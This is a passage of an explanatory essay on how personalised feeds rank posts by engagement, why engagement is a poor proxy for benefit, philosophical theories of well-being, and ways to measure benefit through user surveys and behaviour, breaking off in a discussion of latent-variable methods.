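# Defining and measuring beneficial content for personalised recommender feeds

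## How a personalised feed chooses what to show

A personalised feed is the stream of posts that appears when someone opens an app such as Facebook, Instagram or X (formerly Twitter). Software called a recommender system picks and orders the posts separately for each user, so two people who follow the same accounts can see different things. Similar systems choose films on Netflix and stories on news sites. The older chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows.

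Recommender systems appeared in the mid-1990s on Usenet, the main discussion forum of the early internet. One of the first, GroupLens, asked readers to rate messages with a single keystroke, then used the ratings of similar readers to predict what each reader would rate highly. Netflix began similarly, with star ratings. *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI, explains that most people would not rate each thing they read or watched, so designers turned to what people did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's past clicks.

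Current feeds use many such actions at once. The visible things users do with a post, such as clicking, watching, liking, sharing or replying, are usually called engagement. Most large platforms now rank posts mainly by the engagement they expect each one to get, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a day of discussion with staff from seven platforms. Instagram and Twitter switched to this approach in 2016, and Reddit in 2021.

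### From billions of posts to a few dozen

Moderators and automatic classifiers remove some posts for breaking the platform's rules before they can reach the feed. The rest go through a sequence of steps that *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes as common to many modern systems.

A personalised feed starts by gathering candidate posts. A platform may hold billions of posts, too many to examine closely each time somebody opens the app, so a fast, rough search cuts them to a few hundred or a few thousand. X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed that shows one way of doing this. The system fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts by everyone else, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists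 entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. It then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted.

Next, a model predicts how likely the user is to react to each remaining candidate in each of several ways. X's documentation lists fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting and following the author. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, gives a similar list for Instagram, including the chance that a user will open the comments, turn on a video's sound or scroll on to the next post. Nearly all of these predictions are based on past behaviour. To predict a click on the comment button, the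 system uses how often the user has clicked it before. One exception is a language model's assessment of how informative the post is, which does not use anyone's behaviour.

The system now has a dozen or more predictions for each post and needs a single number to sort by. It gets one from a ranking formula, a weighted sum of the predictions:

score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

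In August 2026, X weighted a like at 0.5, a repost at 1, a follow at 4, a reply at about 5 and a copied link at about 20, according to a Business Insider analysis of the code reported by Social Media Today. Unwelcome reactions had negative weights: −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take an action, not a count of what other people have done, so one report does not cancel out 468 likes. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report. The predicted like adds 0.05 to the score, and the predicted report subtracts about 0.023. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the same code, points to a code comment explaining that the weights partly make up for how rare an action is. The size of a weight therefore reflects more than how much the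 company values that action.

The model learns its predictions from data, but the company sets the weights. At X, these are plain numbers in a settings file, and the company changes them often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from December 2026, Mick tracked the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August through four changes to −55.72, while the weight on a like rose to 0.708. Frequent adjustment is normal across platforms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of terms and adjustments beyond those in the formula above.

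The final rules apply after scoring. Most systems compare the leading posts with one another, because a formula that scores posts one at a time can fill the top ten with posts about the same politician. In X's August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Another step spreads out similar posts. The system then selects 50 posts and checks them for spam, gore and similar content. It shows 35 and uses the other 15 to replace any that the check removes.

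### Three posts and one formula

A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. All of its numbers are invented, the weights included. Suppose a platform uses this ranking formula:

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + 0.5 × expected minutes

P(like) and P(comment) are the predicted probabilities that the user will like the post and comment on it, and the last term is the time the system expects the user to spend on it. Three candidates are left for one user. Post A demonstrates a physiotherapy exercise. Post B is an angry political clip. Post C is a cooking clip made with an AI video generator.

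| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected minutes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, physiotherapy exercise | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| B, angry political clip | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| C, AI-generated cooking clip | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.82 |

For post B the sum is 0.08 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.98. The user sees B first, then C, then A, unless a final rule changes the order.

Post B ranks first only because of comments. It has the lowest predicted chance of a like and the shortest predicted viewing time of the three, but its one-in-ten chance of a comment, multiplied by five, supplies just over half of its score. B would tie with C at 0.78 if the comment weight were 3, and would fall to last place if it were 1. So the order depends a good deal on a weight that an employee set, and the platform could defend several values for it. None of the three terms in the score depends on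 whether the exercise eases a sore back, whether the political clip is accurate, or whether the recipe works.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

The main commercial reason for using engagement is retention, meaning that users keep coming back. Platforms usually track retention by counting how many people use the service each day or month. Without engagement a service has no users, and Partnership on AI points out that this is as true of subscription services and philanthropic projects as of services that sell advertising. Even the BBC, a public broadcaster, has relied on engagement in its recommendations.

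The best evidence comes from experiments that moved some users back to a roughly chronological feed. When Facebook and Instagram did this in 2020, the time those users spent on the app fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 analysis found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In an earlier Facebook trial, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the trial stopped.

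Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these results, call the evidence strong, and it is strong on the amount of use. The published figures measure only time spent and posts seen, though platform staff reported from their own long-running experiments that users also came back less often. We cannot tell from the experiments how much of the difference came from predicting engagement, because the normal feeds also used quality scores and many other terms, and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters for quality and variety.

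Engagement data is also easier to collect than survey answers. Every visit to the app produces it at no extra cost, and it covers every user and nearly every post. People don't open an app to answer surveys, and only a tiny fraction of users do so.

Engagement also shapes decisions outside the ranking formula. A company may set its yearly goals in daily users. Its teams typically test a new feature for one or two weeks and look at the change in clicks and posts viewed before deciding whether to launch it. Such short tests can lead to the wrong decision even by the company's own goals. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos to maximise clicks and began to maximise a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the longer run more users kept coming back. A team that judged the change by clicks in the first fortnight might well have dropped it.

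Platforms have found it hard to choose weights by maximising retention directly. Testing each set of weights takes a large, long experiment, so engineers can try only a few of the possible combinations. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but frequent commenters differ from other users in ways the records do not show, and there is no agreed method of correcting for that. Staff at several platforms have noticed that actions which take time or effort, such as writing a long comment rather than a short one or saving a post rather than glancing at it, tend to be better signs that a user will return.

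### Why a click is weak evidence of good

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviours that designers think correlate with value to somebody, whether the user, the platform or another party. These behaviours do correlate with value, since a post that draws many replies may have told people something important or started a good argument, but the correlation is loose. For clicks, this is partly because a user clicks on a headline before reading the article, so the click reflects what the user expected from the headline. Clickbait, as Partnership on AI describes it, attracts clicks without giving the user corresponding value.

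Actions users take after reading a post are also hard to interpret, because people do the same thing for different reasons. A user may comment to thank the author or insult them, and P(comment) does not distinguish between the two. A like on a singer's photograph from an awards ceremony could be for the singer, the ceremony or the dress. Time spent is ambiguous too, because slower readers spend longer on everything. If older users read more slowly, a system that relies on time will overestimate how satisfied they are. A small share of users also produces most of the engagement, which biases the data towards their tastes. Even if a system could identify exactly what makes people react, it could still misjudge what they value, because people can react to posts they don't value. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who were more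 likely to engage with posts they disagreed with.

Once people who post on a feed know what its ranking formula counts, they produce more of it. Social scientists call this Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure changes its meaning once people use it as a target. Teachers who face consequences for their pupils' test scores teach to the test, and people who want an audience on a feed that counts replies write posts designed to draw replies. X's recent code contains labels for such posts and a note that predicted replies to them should no longer count towards the score. Mick could not confirm that the company had switched this on.

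Retention is a better guide than clicks to whether people find a service worth having, but people also return every day out of habits they would like to break.

### What a feed ranked by benefit would need

A platform could account for benefit while keeping most of its existing recommender system. It could gather candidate posts as before, then predict a benefit score for each one, which estimates how much good the post will do under a stated definition of good. The ranking formula could use this score alongside the engagement terms or in place of them.

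The platform lacks a definition of beneficial content. Post A does little for a user with a healthy back, though it looks like the beneficial one of the three, and post B may be how another user learns of a vote that matters to them. The platform also needs a way to measure, from users' answers or from the post itself, how far a post meets the definition, and it must do this for millions of posts that no employee will ever watch. It needs a rule for combining scores, since a post can be good in one respect and bad in another, or good for one person and bad for the next. It also needs someone entitled to make these choices. At present, company employees set the weights, including the comment weight of 5 that put the angry clip first.

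## What "beneficial" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good only as a means to something else. Pleasure and friendship might be good in this sense, but money is only a means. Most of what a feed delivers is also a means, since a recipe or a news report benefits a user only through its effects. Theories of well-being disagree about which effects count as benefits.

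Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) groups theories of well-being into three families. Hedonism equates well-being with pleasant experience, desire theories with getting what one wants, and objective list theories with having certain good things in one's life. For feeds, it helps to divide desire theories further, because what users want on impulse often differs from what they want after reflection.

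### Pleasant experience

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured both by their intensity and duration. On this view, a post is beneficial if it makes the user feel better on balance, counting how they feel afterwards as well as while viewing it. Hedonism is attractive mainly because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never gets any enjoyment from it.

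The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that gives you whatever experiences you like, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing you are plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. A user who enjoys admiring comments from automated accounts, thinking that people wrote them, is in a milder version of the same situation. Hedonists can reply that people who pursue activities for their own sake usually get more pleasure from them, which would explain why we believe real achievement matters even if only pleasure does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the objection seriously but criticises philosophers who dismiss hedonism after discussing the objection only briefly.

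A more practical difficulty for feeds is how to treat posts that make people angry. Vendrov and Nixon, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about aligning recommender systems with their users' values, suggest that a system could filter out text that predictably has this effect. They also warn that such a filter would suppress justified anger, such as anger at a genocide or at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina, and would bury political positions that regularly upset people. A hedonist could answer that angry citizens sometimes prevent a great deal of later suffering. But a platform can predict a user's mood over the next minute much more easily than the effect of public anger on flood defences, so a score built on pleasure would probably penalise such posts anyway.

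### Satisfied preferences

Desire theories avoid the problem of the experience machine, because someone who wants to write a novel and only seems to write one has not got what they wanted. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophy paper on whether AI systems can have well-being, quotes two earlier writers who call desire theory the dominant view among economists and philosophers. Economists adopted it partly because pleasure is hard to measure and compare between people, whereas they could observe people's choices and infer their preferences from them.

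Ranking by engagement rests on the same reasoning. If choices reveal preferences, and satisfying preferences is what makes life go well, then a platform benefits its users by showing them more of what they click on. On this view, users rather than experts decide what is good for them.

However, people's choices are an unreliable guide to their preferences. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani argued in an article summarised in CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022) that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the example of a user who scrolls past one video and spends twelve seconds on the next. The user may like such videos and want more. Or the video may just have been eye-catching, and the user may not mind either way, may wish they had seen the one they skipped, or may think both are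 a waste of time. The user may also have watched out of hatred, or looked up because their spouse was talking. A recommender that uses only the twelve seconds of watch time will treat all six cases the same.

Even a desire that the system has identified correctly may not be worth satisfying. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free, plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, and severe suffering for anyone who goes without it. If each satisfied craving adds to well-being, then becoming addicted makes life better, which few people believe. By the same reasoning, a feed would count as beneficial for creating an urge to check it and then satisfying that urge many times a day. Desire theorists usually respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, including the desire not to be an addict.

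### Reflective preferences

A reflective preference is what a user would choose after thinking about it, rather than what they do on impulse. There is good evidence that the two differ. An experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), which Brown describes, let people set limits on their own screen time that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people evidently want to use their phones less than they do, but the experiment does not show which posts they would give up.

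*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) applies the distinction to individual items. Each item has some "enrichment", meaning whatever the user genuinely wants from it, and some "temptation", an immediate pull separate from its enrichment. A gripping documentary may have plenty of both. Users choose items based on a mix of the two that varies from person to person.

The main difficulty is that people can reflect and still choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. Offered work as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what the other lives are like, though he might have been happier as a gardener. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) raise a related problem in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*: people often benefit from surprises they did not know enough to want.

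### The impulsive self and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy but can see only their behaviour. It compares the platform to a party host whose guests have emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guests may have loved the chips and want more, or they may hope the host takes the bowl away, even though they would eat more if the host refilled it.

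Their mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and shows the user one item after another.

1. The reflective self gets a value from each item, averaging v, as long as it is still interested.
2. Its interest runs out. After each item there is a probability q that it wants to continue. Otherwise it is done, and further items give it nothing. This is how the model represents diminishing returns.
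3. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead, such as sleeping.
4. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user moves to the next item without considering whether to leave. The paper calls p the "moreishness" of the content.
5. When an item does not appeal to the impulsive self, the reflective self decides. It stays if it is still interested and leaves if it is not.

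A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, it gains v − W per item on average, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user may then be stuck. Until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self, the user keeps watching, at a cost of W each time. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two gives:

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

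expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that it may get stuck there. If expected welfare is below zero, the reflective self does not open it, and both quantities are zero.

Some invented numbers, with W set to 1, show what a platform can and cannot learn from the length of a session.

| Feed | v | q | p | Expected items | Expected welfare |
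| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original feed | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three changes double the length of the session, but one doubles the user's welfare and the other two halve it. In the moreish feed, the user has had enough after five items on average but watches five more. In the padded feed, the user never watches more than they want to but spends longer getting less value, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that produces the longest sessions is not the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

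If the platform starts from the original feed and keeps increasing moreishness, sessions lengthen and welfare falls. At p = 10/11, the average session is 15 items long and leaves the user no better off than if they had stayed away. With any further increase, the user stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and suggest that it explains why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. A platform that measured only session length would record steady improvement until the user left.

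Moreish content is not always bad for people, since they may also value, on reflection, what appeals to their impulses. If value rises along with moreishness, welfare can rise at first and then fall as content becomes more moreish. Maximising engagement also gives users nearly the best result they could have had when none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

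The model's conclusions rest on assumptions rather than measurements of real feeds. It shows that session length alone cannot establish whether users are better off, but it does not estimate how much of Instagram's content appeals to the impulsive self while offering little to the reflective self. It assumes that the mix of content stays the same throughout a session and that users can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which a hedonist might reject if the impulsive self enjoyed itself more. The argument does not depend on a profit motive, and a charity that reordered people's feeds using only their past behaviour would make the same mistake.

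What the user gives up, W, is easy to overlook. A mildly pleasant video can leave a user worse off if it replaces a good night's sleep. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) make the same point about outings in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*. Someone who crosses town in heavy traffic to a highly rated restaurant may enjoy the meal and still wish they had gone to the café nearby.

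### What users would want if they knew more

Vendrov and Nixon propose that recommender systems should serve users' "extrapolated volition", meaning what they would choose if they knew more and had longer to think. This deals with the case of the monk, who might choose the garden if he knew what gardening was like. Similarly, a user who clicks on a miracle cure for back pain would presumably prefer an exercise that helps if they knew the cure was useless.

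Their practical suggestions are more modest. Users could tell the system about long-term goals, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends, and it would adjust its recommendations slightly to help. Once a month it could show them how they had divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, and let them set the division they would prefer. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, suggest asking users to reflect on a month of recommendations and then rate how well the recommendations matched their goals. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), users reflect on the feed they want and then describe it. The paper predicts that this will encourage more purposeful use, but leaves the long-term effects on mental health and attention to future research. Researchers at Georgetown have proposed "long-term user value" as an aim for feeds.

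The obvious objection is that nobody can observe what a better-informed version of the user would want. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Vendrov and Nixon's post, noted that having people deliberate over every item would cost far too much. The system would have to predict their judgements, and it is unclear how well it could do so. Engineers can check predictions of how a user will rate last month's feed against ratings from users who did deliberate, but they have nothing to check against when predicting what someone would want with all the relevant information, because nobody has all of it. Even a simpler hypothetical, how people would have fared without a recommendation, could not be observed in a real setting, so Uğurel and Yabe used simulated travellers to study it.

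Somebody must also decide how much information and time the imagined user gets. The user might reach one answer after ten minutes with a monthly summary and a different one after a year of reading. Even unlimited information may not produce sensible desires. A standard example, made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that a life spent counting grass would be the best one for her.

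The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem for defending extrapolation as a kind of desire theory. Suppose a user has no interest in opera but would love it if she knew more. Showing her an opera lecture today satisfies none of her desires. Anyone who still calls the lecture beneficial is adopting an objective list and using imagined desires to decide what goes on it. The monthly review avoids both objections because it produces opinions that users actually hold. It is therefore the easier target to defend, although it will miss anything that a month's reflection doesn't reveal.

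### Being one's authentic self

Brown gives a different reason for caring about reflective preferences: people want to be true to themselves. The argument draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about which first-order desires to have, such as wanting not to want one. In Brown's example, a woman became a lawyer to please her parents but deep down wants to paint. To live authentically, she must act on the desires she endorses, which requires understanding herself well enough to know what they are.

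Brown thinks that current feeds make it harder for people to act on the desires they endorse, because the feeds learn from signals like watch time that do not reveal those desires. But feeds can also help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The recommendations led her to question her sexuality, though they did not settle the matter for her.

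They can also mislead. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and cuts down contact with her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their choices. Control and self-discovery can conflict, since House would probably never have requested the recommendations that made her think. Brown proposes that the system tell users which groups their behaviour resembles and ask whether they want more of the same.

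The twelve-second video example supports Brown's claim that behaviour leaves a user's considered desires uncertain. How badly feeds frustrate those desires is less clear, because it depends on how often users would choose different posts on impulse than on reflection. Brown's examples also complicate the idea of serving reflective preferences, since a feed helps form the preferences it is supposed to serve.

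This kind of authenticity is separate from source authenticity, which is whether a post comes from who or what it appears to come from. A clip can help someone become the cook they want to be even if it was posted under a false name, and a post from a real friend can reinforce a habit the user is trying to break.

### A list of objective goods

Objective list theories hold that some things, typically including knowledge, health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The best argument for these theories is that people want friends because they think friendship is worth having, so it would be odd to say that wanting it is all that makes it worth having. A platform can also use such a list to check more than moods and clicks, such as whether medical advice is correct.

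Several groups have drawn up lists for social media. To define "positive" posts, *Beyond Likes* (2025) combined psychologists' accounts of individual well-being with research on healthy social media use. Stray and colleagues merged four earlier compilations of values, added some of their own, and asked roughly 40 members of Partnership on AI to rate how much each value mattered for a particular type of recommender. *Alexandria* (2025) brings together many published lists but does not claim that the ones it uses are the best.

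However, a listed good may leave a person, in the words of *AI Wellbeing*, "utterly cold and uninterested". It seems élitist to insist that a chemistry lecture benefits someone who is bored throughout. One response is a hybrid theory, in which a listed good benefits people only if they also enjoy it or want it. Another is to add autonomy to the list, so that running one's own life is itself a good. One can also believe that something is good for people and still oppose pushing it on them, so a platform can use a list to define benefit without accepting paternalism.

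The values on a list can conflict. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder, the user wants dieting videos, and research indicates that such videos are bad for people with that condition. Withholding the videos would put the user's health ahead of their control over the feed, but a list that doesn't rank its values gives no basis for that choice.

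### Benefit to other people

All of these theories concern what is good for the person whose life it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of giving to charity, which may be morally good and good for others, though whether it is good for the giver is an open question. A post can also affect the person who sees it and other people differently. Someone who responds to an appeal for blood donors may lose an afternoon and get a sore arm, but save a stranger's life. A tip about a shortcut through a quiet street saves a driver ten minutes but makes the street less pleasant for residents.

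Recommendations can also affect third parties, and economists call these effects externalities. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues give the real example of driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods, and note that product recommendations can harm the environment. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) describes how some designers already build systems around social aims such as saving energy. Users often care about effects on others too. For example, someone who reports a false rumour already knows it is false and is trying to protect other people.

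A platform could therefore get an honest answer from every viewer about whether a post was worth their time and still know nothing about the harm it did to people who never saw it. Platforms need to estimate benefit to the viewer and benefit to others separately, even if the ranking formula later combines them.

### The three posts again

Suppose the user choosing between posts A, B and C has a sore back and wants to fix it. She regrets most of the political arguments she gets into, and she watches cooking clips to relax, though she rarely cooks.

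| Definition | A, physiotherapy exercise | B, angry political clip | C, AI-generated cooking clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasant experience | Dull now, less pain later | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
| Preferences inferred from engagement | Third | First | Second |
| Reflective preferences | First | Third | Second |
| Objective goods | Health, if the exercise works | Knowledge, if the clip is accurate | Little, unless she learns to cook from it |
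| Benefit to others | Slight | Possibly large, good or bad | Slight |

This user's reflective preferences reverse the engagement formula's ranking. A hedonist would rank C first when considering only how she feels while using the app, but might rank A first when also considering the following month, if the exercise works.

Post B causes the most disagreement. If the clip is accurate and alerts her to a vote on closing the local hospital, it gives her knowledge, even though it spoils her evening and she regrets replying. It may also benefit thousands of other people if she and others turn out to vote. If the clip is false, it may harm those same people, and the formula will still rank it first.

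How much Post C benefits her depends on the recipe. If it works and she tries it, she gains a skill. If the video generator has produced a dish nobody could cook, she has still had a pleasant minute, and a hedonist counts that pleasure in full.

She could tell the platform how each post made her feel and whether she was glad to have seen it, but probably not whether the exercise is safe for her back or whether the political clip is accurate.

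## Measuring benefit by asking and watching users

The most direct way to learn whether a user was glad to see a post is to ask. Facebook and Instagram have both asked users, "Is this post worth your time?" A question like this about a single post is called an item survey. Platforms survey only a small random sample of users and posts, so they need a way to turn those answers into a score for every post that any user might see.

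### From a few answers to a score for every post

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed.

1. Each day the system picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and thousands do so daily.
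2. Engineers weight the answers to make up for people who did not respond, then reduce the five possible answers to two, a match or no match.
3. They train a small model to predict the answer. Its inputs include the predictions that the main ranking system already makes, along with facts about the user and the video.
4. For any user and any video, the model can now estimate the chance of a favourable answer. The ranking formula gives videos with high estimates a modest boost and demotes those with low ones.

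Behaviour therefore still supplies much of the information, but the survey answers determine how much each behaviour counts. If people who watch a certain kind of video to the end tend to answer "not at all", the model learns to give less weight to watch time on those videos.

The predictions are often wrong. Users agreed with 48.3% of the matches picked by the company's earlier rules of thumb and 63.2% of those picked by the new model, so more than a third of the new model's picks are still wrong. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Staff at several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some subjects and users than for others. If a model had been trained mostly on cat videos, for example, they might need to collect extra answers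 about politics.

Rough predictions can still improve a feed used by millions. When Meta tested a feed that used them on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta judged the new feed partly by the same kind of survey question it had used to train the model. The better ratings are good evidence that the feed matched people's interests more closely, but a closer match doesn't always benefit them. For example, someone with an eating disorder may be very interested in dieting videos that could harm them.

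### How the question affects the answer

Small changes in wording can greatly change users' answers. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that users often answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would anger other people. On five-point scales, nearly everyone picks 4 or 5. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so the answers hardly separate a fairly good post from an excellent one. YouTube addressed this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

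In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions: whether a video was worth the user's time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries, then tried to predict whether each person would be back watching videos the next day. Using past behaviour and background information alone, they were right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

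A company that cares about retention should ask the third question. As a measure of benefit, though, it has the same weakness as retention itself, because someone with a habit they want to break can truthfully answer "very likely". The "worth your time" question failed to predict a visit the next day, but that doesn't count against it, since a user may find a video well worth watching and have no reason to come back for another. When the team used predicted answers to the third question for ranking, sessions per user rose by 0.03% over 14 days and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. The paper acknowledges that these results do not establish longer-term value to users.

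People may also give answers that flatter themselves or please whoever is asking. A user might rate a documentary above celebrity gossip because it seems more respectable. Survey designers sometimes avoid this by asking about other people, as in the second question about anger, but they then learn what the user thinks of other people's reactions, not how the user felt.

Platforms sometimes choose the wording of survey questions for reasons other than finding out what users value. Several have tried different wordings until the answers agreed with quality scores they already had. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could use an innocuous question in this way to justify demoting posts it objects to for a more controversial reason.

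### People who do not answer

Every survey also has to deal with non-response. Suppose heavy users make up 20% of a platform's audience but give half of the answers. If 80% of heavy users and 40% of light users say a post was worth their time, the raw average is 60%. Weighting each group by its share of the audience gives 48%. (These figures are invented.)

Bakhshi and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimate each person's chance of responding from their age, region, activity and time on the platform, then give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. The method can correct only for differences the platform has recorded, so if annoyed users dismiss the survey and their annoyance isn't reflected in the data, the weighted average will still be too favourable.

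Mood can also distort ratings, since someone who has had a bad day may rate every video low. Across thousands of people asked at random times, good and bad moods should roughly cancel out, so the average for a popular video will be fairly reliable. A user who has answered only two surveys in a year has given too few ratings for this to happen, which is one reason to predict her answers from those of many other people.

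### Asking at once and asking later

Bakhshi and colleagues asked their question immediately after the video, while the experience was fresh, and showed a thumbnail to remind people what they had seen. They included videos that users had skipped, because a survey limited to finished videos would miss much of what people disliked.

But users can't judge some kinds of benefit immediately. Our user with the sore back can't know yet whether the physiotherapy exercise works. Whatever kept her scrolling may also still be influencing her, so her answer may come from the impulsive self of the two-selves model.

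Some platforms ask users about their last session when they start the next one. Users have had time to reflect by then, but each answer covers dozens of posts and gives little indication of which ones influenced it. This method also misses users who were unhappy enough not to come back.

Regret is another measure that depends on looking back. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a short paper accompanying a report by recommender experts, treats widespread regret, or reports of lost self-control, as a sign that a platform is failing its users. It recommends surveys run from outside the platform as a check. A related idea is to have platforms maximise "unregretted user minutes", the time people spend on a service and do not later wish they had spent differently. A platform might measure this by occasionally asking users how they feel about the past half hour.

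Suppose a user spends 60 minutes a day on an app and regrets 20 of them, which leaves 40 unregretted minutes. After a redesign, she spends 120 minutes and regrets 60. Her unregretted minutes have risen to 60, but she now regrets three times as much of her day. Subtracting regretted minutes from unregretted ones would fix the problem in this example, since the result would fall from 20 to zero. But someone would have to decide whether a regretted minute does as much harm as an unregretted one does good.

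Regret can also conflict with item surveys even when both are accurate. A user may honestly rate each of sixty one-minute videos as worth her time and still regret the hour, because she lost an hour of sleep. She rated each video separately, so her ratings didn't account for the sleep she lost by watching all sixty.

Surveys about life in general avoid this problem but rarely detect an effect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking typically move measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in well-being between those who had the change and those who had gone six months without it. Narrower questions are better at detecting effects. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of comparing oneself unfavourably with other people fell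 by 2%, while general well-being did not change.

### Inferring value from behaviour

Surveys will always be scarce, so a principled way to learn more from behaviour would help. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) proposed one in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* and tried it at Twitter. They treated value as a latent variable, something real that can't be observed directly, like intelligence or political ideology, and treated behaviours as noisy evidence of it.

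In their notation, V is 1 if the user values a recommendation and 0 if not. B₁, B₂ and so on up to Bₙ are behaviours such as clicking and replying, each of which either happens (1) or doesn't (0). The aim is to find

P(V = 1 | A, B₁, …, Bₙ)

the probability that the user values the recommendation, given everything they did. A is the anchor, a behaviour whose connection to value the designer is willing to assume. For Twitter the anchor was the "See less often" button, and the assumption was

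P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0

so that nobody ever presses the button on something they value.

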